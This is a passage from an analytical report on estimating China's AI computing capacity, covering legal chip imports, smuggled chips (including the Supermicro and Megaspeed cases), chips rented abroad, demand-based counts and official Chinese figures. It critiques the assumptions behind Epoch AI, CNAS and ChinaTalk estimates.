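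Company accounts are still the most reliable part of any count of China's AI compute, because the sellers are audited and had no legal reason to hide these sales. An analyst's likely mistakes are also fairly small. For instance, using Nvidia's headquarters basis for the H20 would raise the total to about 540,000 H100e, which is inside the interval.

The total is out of date because it leaves out the H200, for which no orders had been confirmed when ChinaTalk made its estimate. Sales reported since then would add about 94,000 H100e for the quarter to October 2026 and up to 35,000 for the quarter before, bringing the total to between 557,000 and 592,000. But those chips should count only once they enter the mainland, and many may still be in Hong Kong.

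Some of the older chips may no longer work. Chips typically last an estimated three to six years (You et al.), and the A100s date from 2020 to 2022. If all the A100s had been retired, the total would fall by 13%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses Epoch's sales data to estimate that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly eleven times the compute of China's legal foreign chips. The 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled and rented ones, which helps explain why it is lower than the roughly 10% that Epoch estimated from customs records and domestic production.

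A company's accounts record its sale of a chip but not what happens to the chip afterward. The buyer can resell it or move it abroad without changing the seller's revenue. For example, Nvidia's reports don't show how the H20s that Epoch believes are in Huawei's Wuhu campus might have got there.

Remote use is even harder to see in company accounts. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips from an American cloud provider, Nvidia records a sale to an American customer. Nvidia estimates indirect customers' purchases from order information and internal data. It has disclosed that one unnamed AI company contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, but it has published no such estimate for Chinese companies.

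## Counting smuggled chips: estimates from court cases, missing servers and the resale market

The shipments and university purchases that investigators have identified by name total fewer than a thousand H100e. To estimate all smuggling, analysts start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then estimate how much went undetected. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, the most detailed, covers chips that physically entered China through the end of 2025.

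A smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a buyer in China, which it calls resale. A complete count at either stage would give the same total. Epoch estimated that total separately at each stage and then combined the two estimates.

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
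| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

### Adding up the allegations

The diversion estimate begins with 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. Two cases, Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of the total.

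Epoch leaves out smuggling attempts that it knows failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said that 400 A100s reached China and that officers stopped two further deliveries. Epoch's table includes only the 400 A100s from this case.

The rest of the method, in simplified form, is one line:

Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share of it that really reached China ÷ detection rate

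The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that has been discovered. Epoch assumes that the allegations are about 80% accurate overall, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It also adjusts further for individual cases, and these adjustments matter most for the two largest cases.

### Supermicro

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to send them to China. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts this at about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those years.

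The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent on servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they give no figure for other periods. At Epoch's conversion rate, $510 million is about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China, because the indictment also alleges that most of those ordered at the defendants' direction went there and that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many.

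*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. It first said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and controls, according to The Stack's *The SVP, the hairdryer and the $2.5 billion*, and in August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that servers were diverted. It doesn't establish how many, though evidence at a trial of Liaw might.

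### Megaspeed

A Bloomberg investigation reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 until that November. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The remaining 50,000 are the second-largest entry in Epoch's table, at 111,000 H100e.

That conversion assumes 80% of the missing chips were B200s. If they were all H100s, the total would be only 50,000 H100e. A summary of Bloomberg's findings on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, attributes the import figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and says more than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation. Epoch's 80% can therefore be right only if the missing chips were newer, on average, than the imports as a whole, or if well over half of the imports were Blackwell.

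Chips could be missing from Nvidia's catalogue because they were in a warehouse, had been sold to another company in the region or arrived after Nvidia's count, rather than because they were diverted to China. Epoch allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 were diverted.

Analysts can partly check these counts against the power available to Megaspeed. In April 2026 the operator of its Malaysian site ended the company's contract and gave its 68.4 MW to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Even if all of that was IT power, it would run only about 33,000 B200s or 49,000 H100s. The 86,000 chips would have needed 120 to 180 MW, so Megaspeed must have had a good deal of space elsewhere. All 136,000 would have needed 190 to 290 MW. If an analyst added up the capacity of every Megaspeed site and found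 much less than that, the company could not have been running all of its chips. The rest could have been stored, resold or diverted.

Megaspeed's accounts may also help show whether it sold the missing chips. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, when its revenue was $294 million. Epoch values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion, so if Megaspeed sold them and recorded the sales honestly, most of the sales must have come after 2024. That fits with Blackwell chips shipping in volume only in 2025. The 2025 accounts should then show either much higher revenue or a drop in hardware.

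Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted anything. The American government confirmed on 16 November 2026 that it had been investigating the company since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation (The Business Times, *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, 2026). The authorities have disclosed no charges (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*, 2026), and Singapore's police are still investigating. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful, but the company was also examining whether it had complied with export controls (The Citizen, *Spies and silicon chips*). Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*), but it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

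Megaspeed and Company-1 seem to be different firms, so Epoch is probably not counting the same chips twice. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) later described Company-1 as based in Bangkok.

### How much the detection rate matters

Epoch's median detection rate is about 25%, or three undetected smuggled chips for every one in a known case. The table below shows the results for other rates. The middle column includes every allegation in full. The last column counts three quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, then multiplies the sum by 80% to adjust for accuracy. That leaves 153,000 of the 282,000 H100e.

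| Detection rate | All allegations true (H100e) | With discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

At 25%, the discounted figure is somewhat higher than Epoch's median of 530,000, probably because Epoch's ranges for the two big cases aren't centred on their midpoints. But the figures for 10% and 80% are close to the ends of Epoch's interval for diversion, so changing the guess for this one percentage, which nobody has measured, is enough to produce nearly the whole spread.

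The table includes both 60% and 80% because Epoch's 90% interval for the rate is 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The model probably used the footnote's range. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That gives 24.5% for the footnote's range, which matches the median stated there, and 28% for the main text's range.

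The 25% figure draws on research into other crimes. Epoch cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these a better guide than the rate for drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial deception. It adds that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, since one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

That is a reasonable argument for a rate above the share of goods that customs officers seize, but the comparison with tax is loose. A tax authority knows who most of its taxpayers are and can audit a random sample to estimate what it misses, but nobody has done this for chip buyers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), which contains the CNAS estimate, found that a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which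 suggests a lower rate. The length of investigations also suggests a lower rate. A lawyer quoted by Gerut says that most take years, so many cases from 2025 may not be public yet.

A single detection rate for all cases is also doubtful. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people and leaves more records than a sale of 200 chips, so investigators are more likely to find it. If they find 60% of the compute in large schemes and 10% in small ones, the discounted figures would scale to about 215,000 H100e for cases like Supermicro and Megaspeed and 240,000 for the rest, or 455,000 in total. If small schemes are even harder to find, the total could easily exceed Epoch's.

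Scaling up also magnifies any error in the cases. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each alleged H100e adds 3.2 H100e to the total. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China, the estimate would fall by about 250,000 H100e. The missing Megaspeed chips add between zero and 355,000 H100e.

Adding a new case to the estimate can count the same chips twice. Constantin reports that in the autumn of 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At the Supermicro price, that is about 17,000 H100e. If the shipments took place before 2026, entering them in Epoch's table at an unchanged detection rate would raise the total by about 54,000 H100e. But some or all of those servers were presumably among the undetected chips Epoch had already allowed for. An analyst who adds a case should therefore usually raise the detection rate too, though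 it isn't obvious by how much.

### Counting the resellers

The resale estimate doesn't need a detection rate for diversion. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise, and reporters and researchers can count them. The calculation is:

Smuggled chips = number of resellers × chips per reseller per year ÷ share of chips that pass through resellers

Epoch's estimate takes most of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported about 70 sellers, of whom its reporters had contacted 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the real number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Epoch kept both ranges for 2024 and added its own estimate that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves.

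The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year per seller. Multiplying them gives roughly 118,000 chips a year, and dividing that by 82% gives 144,000.

The number of chips per seller is the weakest part of this estimate. News reports collected by Grunewald and Fist suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, which is the bottom of their range. With 75 sellers, that would be only 15,000 chips a year. They had reason to go higher, because reporters also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the largest sellers may avoid reporters. Even so, the midpoint of their range is nearly eight times the reported average, and the difference is based on judgment.

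Sellers may also buy from one another. If a wholesaler sells 1,000 chips to smaller dealers who then sell them to users, adding up everyone's sales gives a total of 2,000. Some sellers may also have had no chips.

For 2025, Epoch widened the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer reports gave a number. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 ban pushed buyers towards smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion in those months, including almost $400 million by one firm. Epoch converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

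As a further check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in late 2024 and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If these averages held for every listing, the sellers would have about 100,000 chips in stock. But only some sellers on one of the sites gave stock figures, and several sellers may have advertised the same goods. The researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

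### Why the combined median is so high

The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure than to the diversion figure, even though Epoch gave diversion more weight. This is because Epoch's computer model repeatedly drew a random value from each estimate's distribution and averaged the two.

Both distributions have a long tail of high values. A very high draw raises an average more than a very low draw lowers it, because the quantity can't fall below zero. Suppose each side is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1,250,000, so the median of each is 500,000. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results, from 200,000 to 1,250,000, with a median of 725,000. Averaging also narrows the range in practice, because an average is extreme only when both draws are extreme in the same direction.

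Fitting a lognormal curve to each side and giving diversion a weight of 60% reproduces Epoch's result almost exactly, with a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million. If an analyst instead treated the two sides as competing estimates and drew each sample from one or the other, with the same weights, the median would be about 590,000 and the interval 190,000 to 1.9 million.

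The second method is easier to defend here. Averaging narrows the interval by assuming that errors on the two sides partly cancel, but the two sides share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale data, and Epoch AI says that some of the chips the Financial Times wrote about may have been Supermicro's. The choice of method matters most at the low end of the range. Epoch calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but under the second method there is about a one in six chance that it doesn't.

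### Whether three estimates are better than one

The CNAS estimate, published in June 2025, covers only 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate, from April 2026, adds a simulation of 2025. Epoch compared both with its own estimate, converting CNAS's chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
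| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The first two figures in the middle column don't add up to the third because ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100e, while Epoch's conversion assumes that about a third of them were the weaker A100s. The chip counts differ less than the compute figures. Across both years, Epoch estimates about 466,000 chips, 23% more than the other two combined, but it assumes a larger share of Blackwells in 2025.

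All of these figures lie within one another's 90% intervals, but that would be hard to avoid with intervals this wide. CNAS's interval for 2024 runs from fewer than 20,000 chips to nearly 800,000.

The three estimates are also far from independent. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and modelled 2025 in a similar way to CNAS. Epoch's resale estimate uses CNAS's formula and most of its ranges for 2024. An error in CNAS's assumption about sales per reseller would therefore shift all three totals in the same direction. All three also rely heavily on press investigations, often the same ones, and both ChinaTalk and Epoch used the Supermicro case. When news of that case broke, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its model, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

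Epoch's diversion estimate, the main new evidence, starts from named cases and doesn't use CNAS's count of sellers. But its result depends on a detection rate that could plausibly be less than half or more than twice the value Epoch chose. Its rough agreement with the resale estimate is therefore weak support for either estimate.

Earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for 2024 was 11 times higher. The scattered evidence shows large-scale smuggling, probably hundreds of thousands of H100e by the end of 2025, but it is consistent with a total of either 250,000 or 1.5 million.

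Better records could narrow that range more than another simulation would. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to the American government whenever more than 100 controlled chips change hands or move abroad within three months. Inspectors could then compare a company's reported chips with the ones on its premises, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed, and count any that are missing.

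## Chips rented abroad: what cloud contracts show about Chinese firms' overseas computing

If the owner of a Malaysian data center rented all its chips to a Chinese company, an inspector who counted them would find none missing. Customs papers and satellite images would show nothing unusual either. The user is named only in the rental contract, which the two sides rarely publish. Court cases are useful for counting smuggled chips but help little with rented ones, because most companies took renting to be legal until the American rule of November 2026.

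Analysts therefore depend mainly on journalists, with some help from tenders, press releases and companies' remarks to investors.

### The clusters that outsiders know about

The best-documented case is INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal, worth up to $100 million, covered 32 Nvidia GB200 systems with 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 chips, which matches the reported count. The chips provide about 5,800 H100e of computing power and would need roughly 5 MW of IT power, far too little for the site to stand out in a satellite search. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer.

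Tencent made a larger deal in December 2025, when it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is 37,500 H100e, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus.

The price alone would have been a poor guide to the number of chips:

Chips rented = contract value ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours × years)

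An analyst who finds a contract's value in a press release often has to guess both the hourly price per chip and the length of the contract. Using illustrative prices, $1.2 billion rents about 7,000 chips for five years at $4 an hour, or about 34,000 for two years at $2 an hour. It may also be unclear what the money buys. Tencent's deal works out to $80,000 per chip and INF Tech's to about $43,000, perhaps because Tencent's figure includes years of power and maintenance, while INF Tech's is the cost of the servers.

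ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably uses more foreign chips than either, but nobody has published a reliable count. ChinaTalk calls ByteDance's Johor cluster with the American cloud company Oracle the biggest variable in its estimate. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report on ByteDance's work with Aolani Cloud in Southeast Asia, but gives no chip count. Some of the rented chips may never have left the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report in The Information, based on two anonymous sources, that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips there from Oracle and that China Telecom had made similar moves with other providers.

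Alibaba reportedly trained its Qwen models in rented data centers in Southeast Asia, as ByteDance did with its Doubao models. There is no public count of the chips used by Alibaba or by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that the American government accused of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, though they may not have obtained it.

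The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers flew from China to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in Malaysian data centers and take the models home (summarised by AFP in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, and that data centers there were free to make their own commercial decisions.

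Only INF Tech's and Tencent's deals come with a chip count. Together they amount to about 43,000 H100e.

### ChinaTalk's million

ChinaTalk's median estimate of the AI compute that China can reach remotely is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Rented compute = (clusters dedicated to Chinese companies + capacity on other foreign clouds) × multiplier for undiscovered use

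ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes and combined the ranges in a simulation like the one it used for smuggled chips. INF Tech's range is narrow because the number of chips is known. The ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers come from tenders and other reports. The first term also includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad themselves, so not all of the total is strictly rented compute.

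The two deals with a chip count account for about 4% of the median, so the estimate depends mostly on deals without one, such as the Johor cluster. If that cluster held 50,000 Blackwell chips, it would add 125,000 H100e, and if it held 250,000, it would add 625,000, more than half of ChinaTalk's total. Once a journalist has identified the tenant, satellite images could help narrow this range, because an analyst can estimate the hall's capacity from its coolers and the two cases would differ by about 420 MW of IT power.

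ChinaTalk's article doesn't give a value for the multiplier, which scales the rest of its estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the use that journalists have reported at about 670,000 H100e. If ChinaTalk's known projects came to the same figure, the total would stay at 670,000 with no undiscovered use, reach ChinaTalk's median with a multiplier of about 1.5, and reach the top of its range with a multiplier of 2.7. Each extra 0.1 in the multiplier would add 67,000 H100e, more than INF Tech's and Tencent's clusters combined.

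A multiplier of 1.5 means that outsiders have found about two thirds of the rented compute, whereas Epoch assumes they have found a quarter of the smuggled compute. Large clusters with big tenants are hard to hide, and the companies had less reason to hide them than smugglers did. But nobody was investigating lawful rentals. ChinaTalk considers the least understood part to be Chinese use of neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for access, but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

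Electrical power offers a rough check on ChinaTalk's total of 1,026,000 H100e. That much computing would need about 860 MW of IT power if it all came from B200s and 1.4 GW if it all came from H100s, five to eight times the power of Horinger. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 GW of IT capacity that developers were building in Malaysia alone over a few years. That capacity could probably hold ChinaTalk's total, but much of it may not have been open when ChinaTalk published its estimate in April 2026. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Chinese customers reserve capacity in the region on contracts of five to seven years, and a reserved hall may still be under construction.

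### Starting from every chip for rent

King's other estimate starts with all the advanced AI chips in the world and removes those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's data | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without compute set aside for American frontier AI developers | 11 million |
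| After sorting the smaller buyers that Epoch groups as "Other" | 9 million |

Chinese companies could reach this upper bound only if they rented every available chip. King considers it far too high and thinks the true figure is probably about 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. That would be 7% of the chips for rent, and ChinaTalk's median would be 11%. Neither share is implausible, but the calculation can't show which is closer to the truth.

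The 9 million ceiling is itself uncertain. Google, Microsoft and Amazon use many of their chips for their own products, and Epoch AI says it is quite unclear what share they rent out. Google matters most because its own chips alone come to almost 4 million H100e. If the 9 million still includes chips that Google keeps for itself, the real ceiling is much lower. The ceiling could also be higher now, because the count stops at the end of 2025 and cloud companies have bought many more chips since.

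The estimates of 670,000 and 1,026,000 are closer together than most figures in this field, but they probably draw on many of the same news stories. King writes that if cloud providers track their Chinese customers' use, they don't share the figure with the public or, as far as she knows, with the American government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS also gave no figure when it announced its rule.

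### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay while data travels. A reader commented that latency shouldn't prevent training abroad, or even most uses of a finished model. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data out of the country were probably the bigger obstacle.

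The reader is right about a cluster in one place. During training, chips exchange results many times a second, but only with other chips in the same building. The developer in China only has to send the data beforehand, monitor the run and collect the model at the end. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal through optical fibre needs at least 22 milliseconds each way, which doesn't affect a run that lasts for weeks. The reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and the engineers with the hard drives also describe companies doing what ChinaTalk thought they probably couldn't.

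ChinaTalk's claim makes more sense if it refers to the million H100e as a single pool. If a company trained one model across chips in Malaysia, Japan and Europe, the delay between the chips themselves would slow the work. The total is therefore a poor guide to the largest model that a Chinese company could train abroad, which depends on its largest single cluster.

Moving the data is a nuisance, though usually manageable. A collection of 15 trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, is 60 terabytes and would take about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. A finished model with a trillion parameters could come back in under 15 minutes. Video is much bulkier. Five petabytes of it would take 46 days over the same line, so carrying hard drives in a suitcase might well be quicker. The engineers may also have used hard drives to avoid attention.

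The legal obstacle depends on what the data contains. Public web pages and computer code should cause a developer less trouble than records of Chinese users' conversations, so a company might train the basic model abroad and refine it at home. It might also prefer to serve Chinese users from chips in China. The problem hardly arises for ByteDance's many users outside China, and some of the company's foreign chips may be running TikTok. Counting all of those chips as capacity for training advanced models would overstate that capacity.

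### What customer checks could reveal

ChinaTalk proposes requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, much as banks do. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, but the Commerce Department had not implemented it when ChinaTalk made its estimate.

The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters to collect part of this information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese persons own or control them indirectly. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The companies keep these records, so BIS would have to collect them before it could compile any totals.

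Licence applications should be more useful. INF Tech's cluster is nearly eight times the rule's threshold of about 750 H100s, and Tencent's is 50 times the threshold. If operators apply as the rule requires, BIS should have a list by mid-February 2027 of most of the large clusters that Chinese companies use. The monthly reports on American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries must name the parties and any additional end users. They must also give the number of chips and their "total processing performance", which regulators calculate from rated operations. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 16,000, so an official could convert the chips to H100e by dividing by that figure.

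The list would have gaps. A customer who rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites would have 14,000 in all without reaching the threshold anywhere. The rule applies to exports and to data centers abroad, so it probably doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok, are exempt, but companies that use the exemption have to file a notice with BIS, which could help separate ByteDance's ordinary business from its model training. Some operators may also hesitate to apply, because BIS maintains that the ban dates from 2023, so applying would amount to admitting past violations.

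Nvidia may soon hold similar information. It has told customers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. To apply that limit, Nvidia has to find out what share of each customer's chips is rented to Chinese firms. The limit would still allow a company with 100,000 chips to rent 49,000 of them to Chinese firms.

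The rule may not last. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law to regulate such services. A company that challenged the rule in court would probably cite both the earlier advice and the campaign.

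The Act would settle the question by letting BIS control remote access as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senators from both parties had introduced their own version in December 2025, but by 17 November 2026 the Senate had not passed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to add stricter chip controls to the year-end defense bill, and the Act might pass as part of that bill. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

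Two other senators have proposed a China AI Power Report Act, which would require the government to assess China's computing capacity every year for three years. Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that the assessment would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and that the first would be due 180 days after the bill became law. It would cover data centers and attempts to evade export controls, among other subjects. The assessment could leave out a million H100e if officials don't also count the chips that Chinese companies rent lawfully in other countries.

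## Adding up China's total: supply counts, demand counts and official figures

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added together its estimates for the four ways Chinese companies get AI chips.

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of the total range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 6% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 38% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 18% |
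| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 39% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The first three rows cover chips in mainland China and come to about 1.82 million H100e. Rented chips in other countries add another million.

ChinaTalk calls rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties", but its range for renting is only slightly wider than its range for smuggling. If China has far more than 2.8 million H100e, smuggling is the most likely reason, because the top of the smuggling range is 893,000 above the median. The most likely reason for a much lower total is that ChinaTalk overestimated renting. Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e would raise the total to about 3.05 million.

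The low ends of the four ranges add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have just added them. That makes the total range too wide, unless the four estimates tend to be too low or too high together. If the errors are independent, a 90% interval would run from roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

### Counting work instead of chips

The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate, in which Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China needs to train its models and run them for users. He also got about 2.8 million H100e. He and Aqib Zakaria, who made the supply count, compared their numbers only after both had finished.

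Corvino estimated that serving all users takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Businesses that connect models to their own software account for 50,000 of these. He got that figure by estimating American demand, partly from an OpenAI report on its business customers, and assuming Chinese demand is 40% as large. He put recommendation systems at 30,000 and a mixed group that includes surveillance and military systems at 45,000, the number he trusts least.

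Some chips are always idle because companies keep spare capacity for busy hours. Corvino assumed that 55% of the chips serving users are working at any moment, so 237,000 working chips imply 431,000 installed ones.

For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He added 50% for suspected underreporting and scaled the result up to all Chinese developers, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, it provides 2,336 hours, so the work would require about 128,000 H100e.

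Together the two groups come to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are active at a given moment, because others are in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e bought.

The last step, dividing by 20%, multiplies the preceding result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and other people's guesses. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Corvino says his method involves "much more vibes-based guessing" than the supply count, and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

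The division also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes them. On average, only about 271,000 H100e would be working, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training. If those are 20% of the total, China has 1.36 million H100e, about half of Corvino's figure. His 2.8 million implies that fewer than 10% are working.

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports a much higher official utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. But that figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and it may measure the share of racks filled, like the 76% reported for Horinger.

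Corvino's conversion of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, into H100e is another weak point. He assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour for businesses, but his figures for casual users imply about 12.5 million. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* quotes a government statistician who put China's daily use at several hundred trillion tokens in July 2026. At 300 trillion a day, China would need 1 million H100e at the faster rate and about 16 million at the slower one. The slower rate can't be typical, because 16 million H100e is most of the AI compute that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

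The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is very weak evidence that they are correct, because Corvino could have arrived at 1.4 million or 3.7 million with equally defensible assumptions.

### The official figure

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, as a reader of ChinaTalk's supply count pointed out. The agency repeated the figure in its *Digital China Development Report 2025*, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a summary by the state trade body CCPIT.

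The official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if the agency counted at 16 bits, and 0.8 million if it counted at 8 bits. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the report specifies FP16 (16-bit), so 1.6 million is the right reading. Local governments probably use the same precision, which supports reading the figures for Horinger and Yiwu as 16-bit too.

The official figure covers facilities in China and is about 12% lower than ChinaTalk's comparable count of 1.82 million H100e in the mainland. This close match supports the supply count better than Corvino's estimate does, because officials count facilities while ChinaTalk mostly counts sales. The two may still cover different chips, since officials might include gaming cards and old processors that ChinaTalk leaves out, while ChinaTalk includes chips that are in storage or have failed.

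The government also doesn't observe all of this compute directly. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reports that a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, or 54% of the total. Figures for the rest presumably come from operators and local officials, who may have reasons to report large numbers.

Other official figures are harder to reconcile. The table gives them in exaflops. One exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, or about 1,000 H100e at 16 bits.

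| Date | Exaflops | Official body |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry |
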